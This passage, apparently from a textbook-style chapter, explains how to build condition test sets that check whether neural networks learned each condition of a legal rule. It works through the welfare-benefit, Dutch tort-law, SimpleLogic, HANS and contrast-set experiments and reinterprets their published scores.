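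An "or" needs the reverse, one test with every input false and one for each input with only that input true. This isolates a single ground of imputability, such as common opinion, which is tested by keeping Fault and Law false while switching Opinion between true and false. Verheij describes a Dutch case of this kind. A roe deer jumped onto the road, and a driver who swerved to avoid it hit an oncoming car. The Supreme Court found no fault but still held the driver liable.

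Cases with two or three grounds of imputability cannot reveal that a network has missed one of them. A network that ignored common opinion would be wrong only when common opinion was the sole ground, which is one of the eight combinations, and would score 87.5% on the imputability set. A network that treated every act as imputable would get the same score, but its errors would be on the combination with no grounds. Tabulating the answers by combination distinguishes the two networks.

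The distance condition is an "exclusive or", so any three of the four input combinations meet the aviation requirement. Hayhurst and colleagues suggest always including the combination in which both inputs are true, because only that one distinguishes an "exclusive or" from an ordinary "or". In the welfare benefit, that combination is the spouse of an out-patient who lives near the hospital.

Seven tests of the benefit's six conditions would be far too few for a network. A program's conditions are written in its code, so engineers can compare the tests with them. A network's code performs the same multiplications and additions whatever rule the network has learned. A network that refuses one 40-year-old may still approve another who has less capital, so the age set has 40,000 cases.

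Researchers have also tried to apply the aviation requirement to the network itself. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) describes a version that treats each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the previous layer as its conditions. Tests could satisfy this version without including a claimant who fails on age alone, because it is defined without reference to the rule. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) argues that covering neurons is less likely to be of direct benefit than dividing up the space of possible inputs, because developers cannot enforce what an individual neuron means and can only investigate it afterwards. A condition test set divides up the inputs by the conditions of the rule.

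### Exceptions and shared features

An exception needs one test in which it should change the outcome and another in which it should not. For justification, the first test uses an act that violates only a right, and making Justified true should remove the duty to repair. The second test adds a violation of unwritten law, and changing Justified should then make no difference. A network that has learned "justified acts never create liability" will pass the first test and fail the second.

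The exception for the purpose of a statutory duty works the same way. Changing Protects from true to false should remove the duty to repair if the act violates a statutory duty, and should have no effect if no statutory duty is involved.

Features that appear in more than one condition are harder to handle. Violating a statutory duty can make an act unlawful, but it also makes the duty's purpose relevant. If the tester varies Statute freely in the unlawfulness set, some cases will be negative because of the purpose condition, and the tester may blame the network's errors on the wrong condition. The unlawfulness set leaves out the eight combinations that would cause this confusion.

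Engineers face the same difficulty. Under the strict definition in DO-178B, if a condition appears twice in a decision, each appearance counts as a separate condition. A tester would have to hold the first fixed while changing the second, which Hayhurst and colleagues say typically can't be done meaningfully. Their solution is to analyse the logic of the decision and check which input is responsible for the change in outcome, even if another input has also changed. Someone testing a classifier on tort law can do the same by checking that the target condition is the only one that fails in each negative case.

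### Thresholds

Sampling ages in steps of five leaves gaps. The age set includes women of 55 and 60 but none in between, so a network that approved women from age 56 would make no mistakes on it. The set is also a weak test of whether the network uses sex. Men and women get different outcomes at only one of the sampled ages, 60, so a classifier that ignored sex and approved everyone aged 60 or over would be right on 39 of the 40 combinations of age and sex.

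Hayhurst and colleagues recommend at least three tests for any numerical threshold: one just below it, one exactly at it and one just above. Their example is a program that should respond when altitude exceeds 2,500. Tests at altitudes of 25 and 32,000 produce both outcomes, but a program with its threshold almost anywhere in between would pass them. Tests at 2,499, 2,500 and 2,501 confirm that the threshold is in the right place.

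For the welfare benefit, these tests would use women of 59, 60 and 61, men of 64, 65 and 66, and distances of 49, 50 and 51 miles. To test the effect of sex, a tester could add a group of claimants aged 60 to 64, half of them men. A classifier that ignored sex would score only 50% on this group. The test for capital needs claimants with £2,999, £3,000 and £3,001. The benefit's wording and its formula give different results for a claimant with exactly £3,000, so the tester must choose between them before labelling that case.

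Three values are enough to test a program that makes a single comparison, but a network's output can rise gradually as age increases over many years, or rise and then fall again. It therefore makes sense to test widely spaced values across the full range, as Bench-Capon did, along with every value close to the threshold.

### Irrelevant features

If a network has learned the rule, its decisions also shouldn't depend on features the rule doesn't use. We can test this by copying a claimant many times, keeping the twelve relevant features the same and drawing new values for the 52 noise features in each copy. The rule gives every copy the same outcome, so if the network's decisions differ, at least one of them is wrong.

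The 1,000 women aged 60 in the age set do not isolate the effect of noise, because their capital, contributions and distance also vary. If the network approves some of them and refuses others, the cause may be the noise, or the network may be treating capital of £2,900 differently from capital of £40. Separate sets of copies, each varying only one possible cause, would show which it is.

Some features matter only in certain cases. Sex should make no difference for a claimant of 80, and a statute's purpose should make no difference if nobody has violated a statute. A tester can check these features where they don't matter in the same way as noise.

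### Why use a network if the rule is known?

Building these sets requires a written rule, which raises the objection that anyone who has the whole rule could apply it directly. The objection is correct for the hospital benefit, because the formula is short and always correct, and a benefits office would have no reason to replace it with a network. Steging and colleagues say much the same about tort law, where a simple lookup table would most likely be enough if all the possible cases are available.

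Researchers use such rules to test whether the method works before applying it where they cannot check the answer. In the seminar slides *Responsible AI*, Steging moves from a fictional rule with artificial data to a real law with artificial data, and then to real court decisions. Steging's advice for a domain without a known structure is "Test what you do know."

Testing one condition can require little knowledge of the others. Suppose an office knows that claimants must be of pensionable age but has no reliable account of the other conditions. It can take claims that it correctly approved, change each claimant's age to 40 and see whether the network now refuses them. The original claimants met every condition, including those the office doesn't know, so the altered claimants fail on age alone. Researchers who work with text similarly edit one detail of a document and leave the rest unchanged.

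This works only if the condition is necessary for approval and changing its features does not affect another condition. For example, statute would be a poor feature to alter in a tort case. The office must also be confident that the original approvals were correct.

Partial knowledge is useful even where the formula is complete, because the formula for tort law starts from facts that are hard to establish. For example, whether an act violated proper social conduct can depend on how likely the damage was and how difficult precautions would have been, and no formula in this section determines that. A network might help assess such questions from a case file, and a test set could still check whether it combines the answers as the statute requires.

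No test set can reveal that a network has missed a condition nobody has thought of, and inspecting the weights does not solve this problem. Judging by the weights of Bench-Capon's networks, sex did not appear to matter more than some of the noise features, and he found its effect only because he knew to vary it together with age.

### Claimants who could not exist

Another objection is that the test cases may look nothing like real ones. The age set includes married five-year-olds who have paid contributions for at least four of the last five years. In the damage set for tort law, every negative case is impossible, because the act caused damage that nobody suffered. A network's answers to such cases reveal little about how it would classify real ones.

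The tester can often remove the impossible cases and still test the condition. A test set for age that began at 40 would still show whether the network applies the age condition, although its share of positives would be higher. Damage and causation cannot be separated in real life, but the tester can combine them into one condition, "the act caused damage", and make both features false in the negative cases.

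Unusual cases do not always make a test faulty. Multi-failure training data also contains five-year-olds, but nearly all of them fail some other condition too. The age set depends on children who meet every other condition, and that combination is new to the network. If Bench-Capon was right that people seldom apply for a benefit without some chance of getting it, a claimant of 58 who meets every other condition is also more like a real applicant than most of the ineligible claimants in the training data.

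A condition test set alone is not enough for a benefits office to estimate how many wrong decisions to expect. If the network approves 90% of otherwise eligible claimants who are too young, and 20 such people apply each year, the office should expect about 18 wrong approvals a year. The test set can supply the 90% figure if the ages in it resemble those of the applicants, but the number of applicants has to come from the office's own records.

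## Reading the scores: what the welfare and tort-law experiments found

The networks that Bench-Capon trained in 1993 and those that Steging and colleagues trained in 2021 did well on ordinary test cases but, in most experiments, much worse on cases that isolated one condition. The published scores are easy to misread. Networks that approved nearly everybody scored 52% on one test, and networks that misclassified most of the cases failing the tested condition scored 91% on another.

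### The 1993 networks

Bench-Capon reported on three networks. The first had a single hidden layer of 12 nodes, the second had layers of 24 and 6, and the third had layers of 24, 10 and 3. He tried other shapes as well and found that they made little difference. After training on 2,400 multi-failure cases, the networks gave these results:

| Hidden layers | Regular test set | Single-failure test set | Age, with all else in order | Distance, with all else in order |
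|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.25% | 72.25% | Approves at every age | Approves at every distance |
| 2 | 98.90% | 76.67% | Approves at every age | Approves at every distance |
| 3 | 98.75% | 74.33% | Approves from far too young an age | Approves at every distance |

The last two columns come from response curves, which plot the network's output. If a network followed the rule, its output would stay at 0 until age 60 for women and 65 for men, then jump to 1. The networks with one and two hidden layers gave an output near 1 even for small children, and sex made no difference. With three hidden layers, the output depended on age and sex, but it rose much too early, and the gap between women and men was 15 years instead of five.

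In the correct plot for distance, the line for in-patients' spouses drops from 1 to 0 at 50 miles, and the line for out-patients' spouses rises from 0 to 1. All three networks produced a flat line close to 1.

The only network that responded to age at all had the lowest regular score, and Bench-Capon concluded that the best performance does not guarantee the soundest rationale. The ranking is unreliable, because on 2,000 test cases 99.25% means 15 mistakes and 98.75% means 25, and a difference of ten could easily be due to chance. Testing one network of each shape also doesn't show that a third hidden layer helps with age, and in the 2021 replication the third layer did not help at this size of training set. But his conclusion doesn't depend on the ranking, because two networks with almost the same score responded to age quite differently.

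The single-failure scores do not rank the networks correctly on age either. The network with two hidden layers scored best but ignored age completely, so it must have done better on some other condition. Because a single-failure test set pools all six conditions, a low score shows that a network has failed to learn something but doesn't identify which condition it missed.

### Fifty networks of each shape

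The 1993 paper left out details such as the learning rate, so Steging and colleagues could not copy the experiment exactly. They kept the layer sizes and used standard modern software, with the type of node that was most common in 1993. For each setting they generated new data, trained a network and tested it 50 times over. These are the average scores, in percent:

| Training cases | Hidden layers | Regular | Single-failure | Age set | Distance set |
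|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 1 | 98.97 | 72.39 | 52.14 | 50.05 |
| 2,400 | 2 | 98.87 | 72.56 | 53.19 | 50.06 |
| 2,400 | 3 | 98.92 | 70.97 | 50.45 | 50.03 |
| 50,000 | 1 | 99.80 | 80.98 | 60.22 | 64.44 |
| 50,000 | 2 | 99.79 | 83.49 | 65.04 | 66.50 |
| 50,000 | 3 | 99.78 | 82.89 | 64.45 | 64.20 |
| Always "eligible" | | 50 | 50 | 42.5 | 50 |
| Always "not eligible" | | 50 | 50 | 57.5 | 50 |

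The bottom two rows are baselines, the scores of classifiers that give every claimant the same answer. On the distance set, the networks trained on 2,400 cases did no better than either baseline. On the age set, they scored below the classifier that refuses everyone, but they had not learned the age condition backwards. Their regular scores show that they approved nearly all eligible claimants, so they more closely resemble the classifier that approves everyone, which they beat by 8 to 11 points.

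If a network approves every positive case, its score on a condition test set shows how many of the negative cases it got right:

```
share of negative cases refused = (accuracy − share positive) / (1 − share positive)
```

For the networks with one hidden layer and 2,400 training cases, this gives (0.5214 − 0.425) / 0.575, so they rejected about 17% of the claimants who were too young. The formula's assumption is nearly right for these networks because half of the regular test cases are positive, so a network that scores 99% on them can misclassify at most 2% of the eligible claimants.

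The same formula works for the other sets. In the single-failure set, each condition accounts for a sixth of the ineligible claimants, so we can also subtract the age and distance groups to estimate how the networks treated the rest. The table shows the share of ineligible claimants the networks refused, grouped by the one condition each claimant failed.

| Training cases | Failed on age | Failed on distance | Failed on one of the other four |
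|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 14% to 19% | 0.1% | about 60% |
| 50,000 | 31% to 39% | 28% to 33% | about 80% |

According to these estimates, the networks trained on 50,000 cases refused about a third of the claimants who failed on age or distance and approved about a fifth of those who failed on something else. Both rates differ from those of the pure age-and-distance shortcut, but the differences roughly cancel out in the single-failure score. The networks therefore averaged 81% to 83%, close to the shortcut's 83.3%, even though they had not learned exactly that shortcut.

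Bench-Capon's account, in which the networks discovered four conditions and missed two, is too simple, at least for the replicated networks. Bram Rijsbosch, a bachelor's student whom Steging supervised, tested all six conditions separately in *Behind the Rationale of Neural Networks* (2021). Averaged over 100 runs, networks trained on 2,400 multi-failure cases scored about 86% on the spouse and absence conditions and below 80% on the other four, including 50% on distance. They learned none of the six perfectly, yet they scored over 98% on regular cases.

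Rijsbosch suggests that the networks may have learned some other pattern. A running total would fit the figures. Each failed condition would count against the claimant, and the network would refuse only when the total was high enough. Such a network would refuse a claimant who fails four conditions but might approve someone who fails only one.

### What more data changed

The results for the larger training sets do not quite rule out that a lack of data explains what the 1993 networks missed. With about 21 times as many cases, the networks refused roughly twice as many of the claimants who were too young and began to respond to distance. Even 50,000 multi-failure cases include only about 50 claimants who fail on age or distance alone. The experiment shows that a training set that seems large can still leave both conditions mostly unlearned, but the networks might have learned more from a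 million cases.

The regular test scores barely showed the improvement. With the large training set instead of the small one, the average regular score was less than one point higher, while the distance score was 14 to 16 points higher. Among networks trained on 50,000 cases, scores for the three network shapes differed by no more than 0.02 points on regular cases but by almost five points on the age set.

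A list of the features these networks relied on would also have made them look better than they were. In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI* (2021), Steging, Renooij and Verheij found that distance and patient type strongly influenced networks that still approved about 70% of the claimants at the wrong distance.

### Why one network is not enough

An average over 50 networks can hide large differences between them. With 2,400 training cases, the standard deviation was three to five points for the age scores, depending on the shape of the network, and about a tenth of a point for the distance scores. So none of the networks learned much about distance, but the amount they learned about age varied from run to run. A single trained network might have rejected hardly any children or a quarter of them. Bench-Capon's three networks, two of which ignored age while the third used it badly, look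 typical of such a group.

The spread also helps to decide which differences are real. With 50 runs, the uncertainty in an average is about a seventh of the standard deviation, or between 0.5 and 0.8 points for the age scores at 50,000 cases. Two hidden layers scored 65.0% and one scored 60.2%, a difference too large to be luck, but the difference between two and three layers could be.

Each run used new data and a newly trained network, so the published spread reflects variation in both data and training. A benefits office usually has one set of past decisions. To measure how much its results depend on chance in training alone, it would train several networks on that set with different random seeds and run the condition test sets on each.

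### What a response curve adds

Two networks can have the same score on a condition test set and need quite different corrections. On the age set, a network that approved women from age 20 and men from age 35 would be right on 26 of the 40 combinations of age and sex, or 65%. A network that approved women from age 50 and men of every age would score the same. A plot of output against age would distinguish them. The first network's lines for women and men would both rise much too early, while the second's line for women would rise at nearly the right age and its line for men would be flat.

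A curve can also show an influence that changes no decisions. Suppose a network approves a claimant whenever its output is above 0.5. If being too young lowers the output from 0.99 to 0.70, the network has learned something about age, but it still approves the claimant, so its accuracy on the age set doesn't improve.

Steging and colleagues plotted such curves for the networks with three hidden layers. With 2,400 multi-failure training cases, the curves had much the same pattern as in 1993. With 50,000, they were closer to the correct shape but still well short of it.

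Each point on these curves is an average over 50 networks and 1,000 claimants, and averaging can produce a shape that no single network has. If 20 networks applied the age condition perfectly and 30 approved everyone, the average output for a 40-year-old would be 0.6. A reader could take this to mean that the networks gave intermediate outputs, when each one gave either 0 or 1. Networks that switch sharply from 0 to 1, each at a different age, would also average to a gentle slope. Drawing a thin line for each network avoids the problem.

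### Two conditions and no noise

The networks might have missed the age and distance conditions because networks of this size cannot represent them. Steging and colleagues tested this with the reduced version of the benefit, which has only those two conditions and four inputs. They kept the hidden layers the same and trained on 50,000 multi-failure cases.

| Hidden layers | Regular | Single-failure | Age set | Distance set |
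|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.61% | 99.20% | 99.88% | 98.14% |
| 3 | 99.48% | 99.01% | 99.70% | 98.06% |

The response curves were close to the correct shape and changed at the right ages and the right distance, so the hidden layers were large enough for both conditions. However, the regular scores were slightly lower than the 99.8% that the networks scored on the full benefit while missing much of the rule, so comparing the two groups by regular accuracy would have favored the wrong one.

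The remaining mistakes on distance may be small. The distance set combines distances from 0 to 100 miles, in steps of five, with both patient types, giving 42 combinations. A network that put the limit at 51 miles instead of 50 would get two of them wrong and score 95.2%. The networks averaged about 98%, so their errors amounted to less than one combination on average, and all of them could be at exactly 50 miles.

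The reduced version drops the 52 noise features and four of the full benefit's conditions. Rijsbosch found that reducing the noise did not solve the problem, and neither did more data or deeper networks. This suggests that the improvement came mainly from removing conditions. With only two conditions, ignoring distance lowers accuracy by nearly ten points instead of 0.04.

### Other methods on the same benefit

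Other learning methods besides neural networks can also do well on the welfare data while missing part of the rule. Steging and colleagues review several earlier attempts that used methods that produce readable rules. HeRo, a program Johnston and Governatori designed to learn rules with exceptions, reached high accuracy with rules that did not include contributions. Another project, which searched the data for features that often occur together, had trouble with distance even though the researchers had already removed the noise features and divided age into the right bands.

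In a third project, Možina and colleagues had an expert explain to a rule-learning program why particular claimants should fail. The contributions condition again gave the most trouble. After the expert had explained six misclassified cases, the program's rules were very accurate, with only the distance limit slightly wrong.

Contributions were hard for the rule learners, while distance was the hardest condition for the networks. This is probably because a count is awkward to write as separate rules. A claimant fails the contributions condition if any two of the five payments are missing, so covering every pair takes ten rules. A network can compute the count as a sum of five inputs. Ignoring contributions would lower accuracy on multi-failure data by only about 0.1 points, so adding the ten rules would improve a rule learner's accuracy very little. The data determine how much accuracy is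 lost by missing a condition, but which condition is missed also depends on the method. A tester who switches methods should therefore test every condition again.

### Tort law

For Dutch tort law, Steging and colleagues used networks with ten inputs and the same hidden layers as before. They first trained the networks on 5,000 cases that covered the whole domain. The networks with one and two hidden layers then classified all 1,024 possible cases correctly in every run, while those with three averaged 99.76% on the full domain and 99.5% on the imputability set. Because the networks had already seen these cases in training, the scores show that they could store the right answers but don't show whether they could work out new ones.

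The more informative experiment used 500 training cases, half of them positive. They included 362 of the possible cases (35.35%), which exactly matches the total for all 112 positive cases plus 250 different negative ones. The networks therefore probably saw every positive case in training, but only about a quarter of the 912 negative cases.

| Classifier | Regular | All 1,024 cases | Unlawfulness set | Imputability set |
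|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer | 98.45% | 97.24% | 92.80% | 91.22% |
| 2 hidden layers | 99.03% | 98.27% | 95.71% | 94.38% |
| 3 hidden layers | 98.23% | 96.83% | 92.96% | 91.45% |
| Always "duty to repair" | 50% | 10.9% | 66.7% | 87.5% |
| Ignores only imputability | 99.1% | 98.4% | 100% | 87.5% |

The bottom row describes a hypothetical classifier that treats every act as imputable and applies the other four conditions perfectly. It would misclassify only 16 of the 1,024 cases. None of the three kinds of network did as well on average, either on regular cases or on the full domain. A score of 98% or 99% on regular cases is therefore no evidence that a network has learned imputability.

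The scores on the unlawfulness and imputability sets look similar, at 93.0% and 91.5% for the networks with three hidden layers. Interpreting them requires separate error rates for positive and negative cases, which the paper does not give but which can be worked out from its other scores. Half of the regular cases are negative, and the networks with three hidden layers were wrong on 1.77% of regular cases overall. If all the mistakes were on negative cases, the networks were wrong on 3.54% of those. On the full domain, that would be 32 of the 912 negative cases, for a score of 96.8%, which matches the published figure. The same calculation reproduces the published scores for the other two kinds of network. So in nearly every mistake, the network predicted a duty to repair that the law does not impose.

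Since the networks got all the positive cases right, subtracting those from the total correct gives the number of negative cases they got right. The unlawfulness set has 56 negative cases, and the networks with three hidden layers got about 44 of them right on average, or 79%. The imputability set has 16 negative cases, and the same networks got about five right, or 32%. The networks with one hidden layer did about the same, and those with two got about 49 of the 56 and nine of the 16. So although accuracy differed by only a point and a half, the networks had learned the unlawfulness condition far better than the imputability condition.

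The training data help to explain the gap. If the training set contained 250 of the 912 negative cases, an average network was trained on about 15 of the 56 cases that fail only on unlawfulness and about four of the 16 that fail only on imputability. The networks got far more of the unlawfulness cases right than they were trained on, so they must have generalised on that condition. On imputability, the networks with one or three hidden layers got hardly more cases right than they were trained on.

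Even so, some of the networks with one hidden layer had learned much of the imputability condition from 500 cases, while others had learned almost none of it, so they had not all just memorised four or five cases. On the imputability set, these networks got about five cases right on average, with a standard deviation of four points, or also about five cases. Since no network can get fewer than zero right, the spread could only be that large if at least one network got ten or more of the 16 right and at least one got two or fewer.

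### The Matthews correlation coefficient

Accuracy is a poor summary of performance when 87.5% of the cases in a test set are positive. A common alternative is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which uses all four possible results: true positives (TP), false positives (FP), true negatives (TN) and false negatives (FN).

```
MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP) × (TP + FN) × (TN + FP) × (TN + FN))
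```

A perfect classifier has an MCC of 1, one that is always wrong has −1, and guessing gives about 0. If a classifier gives every case the same answer, the formula divides zero by zero, and the MCC is set to 0 by convention.

A network that correctly classifies all 112 positive cases in the imputability set but only two of the 16 negative ones would have 112 true positives, no false negatives, two true negatives and 14 false positives.

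```
accuracy = (112 + 2) / 128 = 89%

MCC = (112 × 2 − 14 × 0) / √(126 × 112 × 16 × 2)
    = 224 / 672
    = 0.33
```

When there are no false negatives, the MCC is the square root of the product of two shares: the share of the network's positive answers that are correct (here 112 of 126) and the share of negative cases that it classifies correctly (two of 16). Because the second share is small, the MCC is low however many positive cases there are.

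The MCC still depends on the mix of cases. Steging's seminar slides give an MCC of 0.2582 for imputability, alongside an average accuracy of 91.45%. A network that recognises all 112 positive cases and two of the 16 negative cases has an MCC of 0.2582 if the two classes carry equal total weight. If every case counts equally, its MCC is 0.33. Two MCCs are therefore comparable only if the test sets have the same share of positive cases. For a set this small, it is clearer to report the counts.

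### Mean outputs that do not fit

Steging and colleagues report the average output separately for positive and negative cases, using networks with three hidden layers trained on 500 cases. In both the unlawfulness and imputability sets, the average for positive cases is 1, as it should be. For negative cases it should be 0, but it is 0.018 in the unlawfulness set and 0.875 in the imputability set. From the 0.875 average, they conclude that the networks wrongly treated the act as imputable in 87.5% of the negative imputability cases and had "largely ignored the concept of imputability".

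These averages cannot come from the same networks as the accuracies. An accuracy of 92.96% on the unlawfulness set means the networks misclassified about 21% of the negative cases. Each of those mistakes has an output above 0.5, so the average output would have to be at least 0.1. For imputability, the average is instead too high for the accuracy. The networks must have misclassified about 68% of the negative cases, and even if every mistake had an output of 1 and every correct answer an output just below 0.5, the average could not exceed 0.84.

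The two averages, 0.018 and 0.875, match the fractions 1/56 and 14/16. A single network would produce them if it misclassified one of the 56 negative cases in the unlawfulness set and 14 of the 16 in the imputability set. The MCC in Steging's slides also matches a network that recognised two of those 16. The reported figures may come from one run instead of the average, but the paper doesn't say so.

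The accuracies are the safer figures, since they are consistent across the regular set and the full domain. They support a weaker form of the main conclusion. The networks with three hidden layers wrongly found a duty to repair in about two-thirds of the cases that fail on imputability alone, rather than seven-eighths. On unlawfulness, they were wrong in about a fifth of the negative cases, rather than the one in 56 that the average output suggests.

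### A rule that the networks nearly learned

Not every rule produces a large gap between regular and condition scores. In *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data* (2023), Steging, Renooij and Verheij used a rule that legal experts wrote to represent Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to a fair trial. Each case has 32 yes-or-no facts, and there is a violation if all five conditions, which they call issues, hold. They trained networks on 5,000 artificial cases and reported the average MCC over 100 runs, multiplied by 100.

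| Test set | MCC × 100 |
|---|---|
| Regular | 99.49 |
| Issue 1 | 100.0 |
| Issue 2 | 99.80 |
| Issue 3 | 93.09 |
| Issue 4 | 99.99 |
| Issue 5 | 94.94 |

Issue 1 depends on a single fact, and issues 2 and 4 each require three facts to be true together. Issues 3 and 5 have a more complex structure, and the networks learned them less well. As with the welfare benefit, the regular score did not show which conditions the networks were weak on. But the weakness was much milder than in the welfare networks, which had to find twelve relevant features among 64, some of them numerical. When Steging and colleagues varied the number of training cases from 10 to 40,000, the scores on the regular set and on the issue sets rose together.

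## Carrying the test over to text and images

In the welfare data, a claimant's age is a number in a column, and a tester can change it without changing anything else. If the claim were a letter, it might give a date of birth, mention a retirement party or leave age out altogether, and a classifier would have to recognise the condition in the text before applying it. A tester who changed the writer's age to 40 would also have to remove the sentence about her fiftieth wedding anniversary, or the letter would contradict itself. In a photograph or an X-ray, it may be impossible to change one condition alone.

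The labels are less certain too. A program calculated the outcome of every welfare claim from the formula, but people label most texts and images, and they can disagree or make mistakes. Researchers have adapted the condition test set in several ways, depending mainly on how much of the rule they can write down.

### Logic problems in English

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, studied a task whose rule is completely known even though its inputs are sentences. Each of their SimpleLogic problems gives some facts about Alice, some if-then rules and a query. The answer is "true" if the query follows from the facts and rules, and "false" otherwise. The real problems use adjectives, but letters show the structure better:

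```
Facts:    B, C
Rules:    A and B → D     B → E     B and C → F

Query F:  true
Query D:  false, because nothing establishes A
```

A problem can take up to six steps of this kind. The adjectives come from a fixed list of 150 and their meanings don't matter, so a model needs no knowledge of the world.

The model was BERT, which Google released in 2018. Zhang and colleagues first showed that BERT can represent the correct procedure. They set its weights by hand so that one layer reads the problem and each later layer carries out one step. This network solved every problem of up to ten steps.

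They then trained BERT in the usual way, on problems from two generators. The "rules-first" generator picks facts and rules at random and works out the answer. The "labels-first" generator decides at random which adjectives are true of Alice and then picks facts and rules that fit. Either one can produce any problem in the space. These are the scores, in percent, for problems of different lengths:

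| Training problems | Test problems | No steps | 3 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | Rules-first | 99.9 | 99.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules-first | Labels-first | 99.8 | 96.0 | 57.3 |
| Labels-first | Labels-first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.0 |
| Labels-first | Rules-first | 97.3 | 54.2 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.4 | 95.6 |
| Both | Labels-first, altered | 98.1 | 80.3 | 55.2 |

The correct procedure is the same whichever generator made the problem, so a network that had learned it would do well in every row. Networks trained on both kinds of problem did well on both, but did poorly again when Zhang and colleagues altered the labels-first generator to allow more alternative proofs. As with Bench-Capon's single-failure test, a low score does not show which part of the rule the network has failed to learn.

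One of the shortcuts is the number of rules in a problem. In rules-first data, the answer is "true" for 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and for 92.7% of those with 80. This is partly due to the generator and partly due to logic, since adding a rule can make a query provable but never unprovable. To test whether BERT used the count, Zhang and colleagues built a test set in which it no longer predicted the answer for problems with up to 80 rules. The network trained on rules-first data then scored 88.3% on six-step problems, down from 95.5%.

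They attribute the whole drop to the rule count, which probably overstates its effect. A network trained on balanced problems also scored 2.6 points lower on the balanced test than on the ordinary one, so the balanced problems seem somewhat harder in themselves. The rule count could explain the remaining four or five points.

In the welfare data, a tester could remove the shortcut by generating claimants who fail one condition. These problems have far more possible shortcuts, and the shortcuts combine. Among problems with 15 facts, 58 rules and a certain average rule length, 99.1% have the answer "true". Getting equal numbers of "true" and "false" answers for that one combination would require generating at least 55 times as many problems and discarding most of them.

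### Sentences that defeat a suspected shortcut

For most language tasks, nobody can write down the rule. In natural language inference, for example, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. A tester can't list the conditions for this, but can often guess which shortcuts would work on the training data.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models decide whether a premise implies a hypothesis by checking whether all the hypothesis's words appear in the premise. This shortcut gives the right answer for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". If the premise is instead "The actor was paid by the judge", the words are the same but the hypothesis no longer follows. A model that relies on shared words will give both pairs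 the same answer.

The shortcut usually gives the right answer in training. In MNLI, a standard collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 pairs with complete word overlap in which the hypothesis follows from the premise and 261 in which it doesn't, so the shortcut is right for 89% of these pairs. About half of the 261 have a negation in the premise but not the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle those with a second shortcut about negation and keep the first.

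Their test set, HANS, has 30,000 pairs, half of which contradict one of three related shortcuts. A program filled in sentence templates, using nouns and verbs that make sense in any combination, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis merely because it was absurd. BERT scored 84% on ordinary MNLI test pairs. On HANS it did as follows:

| Shortcut | A pair on which it fails | Correct when the hypothesis follows | Correct when it does not |
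|---|---|---|---|
| All the words are in the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
| The hypothesis is an unbroken string of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
| The hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

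The average is about 55%, and a model that always answered "follows" would score 50%. As with the tort-law networks, almost all the mistakes are in one direction, which is visible only when the two answers are scored separately. Three older kinds of model did no better overall.

Difficulty alone does not seem to explain BERT's errors on HANS. Crowd workers scored 76% on it, well below the 92% that an earlier study had reported for crowd workers on MNLI. But they did about equally well on both halves, with 75% where the hypothesis follows and 77% where it doesn't, while BERT scored near 100% on one half and near zero on parts of the other. Three linguists averaged 97% on HANS.

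The leading models that replaced BERT are also sensitive to shared words. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that large language models tended to do worse on inference when the two sentences shared fewer words and were longer, and suggested that high overlap may explain their good results on metaphors. This correlation across existing datasets is weaker evidence than HANS, where the sentences were built so that relying on overlap gives the wrong answer.

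### Small edits that change the answer

A tester with no particular shortcut in mind can start from real test cases. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed that the creators of a dataset take cases from its test set and make small changes that alter the correct label. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set. The edited versions keep most of the original's accidental clues, but those clues now point to the wrong label.

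One of their tasks is parsing, or working out the grammatical structure of a sentence. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase "with local US commanders" belongs to "talks". If the ending is changed to "with great urgency", the new phrase belongs to "demanded". A parser that has learned only that "talks with" is a common expression will get the edited sentence wrong.

Gardner and colleagues edited cases from ten datasets, usually taking one to three minutes for each. Besides accuracy, they reported consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets every version right. Five of the datasets have one edit for each original, which makes the scores easy to compare. These are the results for three of the five:

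| Task | Originals correct | Edits correct | Both correct | Both, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% | 79.0% |
| Does an argument support a claim? | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% | 77.4% |
| Which word does the phrase belong to? | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% | 29.8% |

The last column is a new calculation, the product of the first two scores. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, recommend comparing consistency with this product because a low consistency score can look alarming when it only follows from the two accuracies. They tested four current language models on pairs from two other datasets and found that consistency was always within 0.8 points of the product.

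By that standard, consistency adds nothing for film reviews and arguments. The fall from 93.8% to 84.2% is already the finding. Consistency does add something for the parser, whose percentages correspond to 97 originals, 69 edits and 26 complete pairs out of 150, so it got exactly one of the two sentences right in 114 pairs. If the phrase can belong only to the noun or the verb, a parser that makes the same choice both times will get exactly one right. Gardner and colleagues write that the parser was almost always unable to change its choice. By these counts, it kept the same choice in about three-quarters of the pairs, which is still strong evidence that it paid little attention to the end of the sentence.

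They also checked whether the edits had made the cases harder for people. On film reviews, researchers who had not written the edits scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions. On a reading task that asks who or what a word refers to, their accuracy dropped by almost seven points, so part of the model's 15-point fall on that task may be because the edited cases were harder.

### Testing a written definition

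Content moderation falls between tort law and film reviews, because a written definition exists but applying it takes judgement. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members for belonging to it. This can be read as three conditions: the text is abusive, it targets a protected group or a member of one, and it does so because of that membership.

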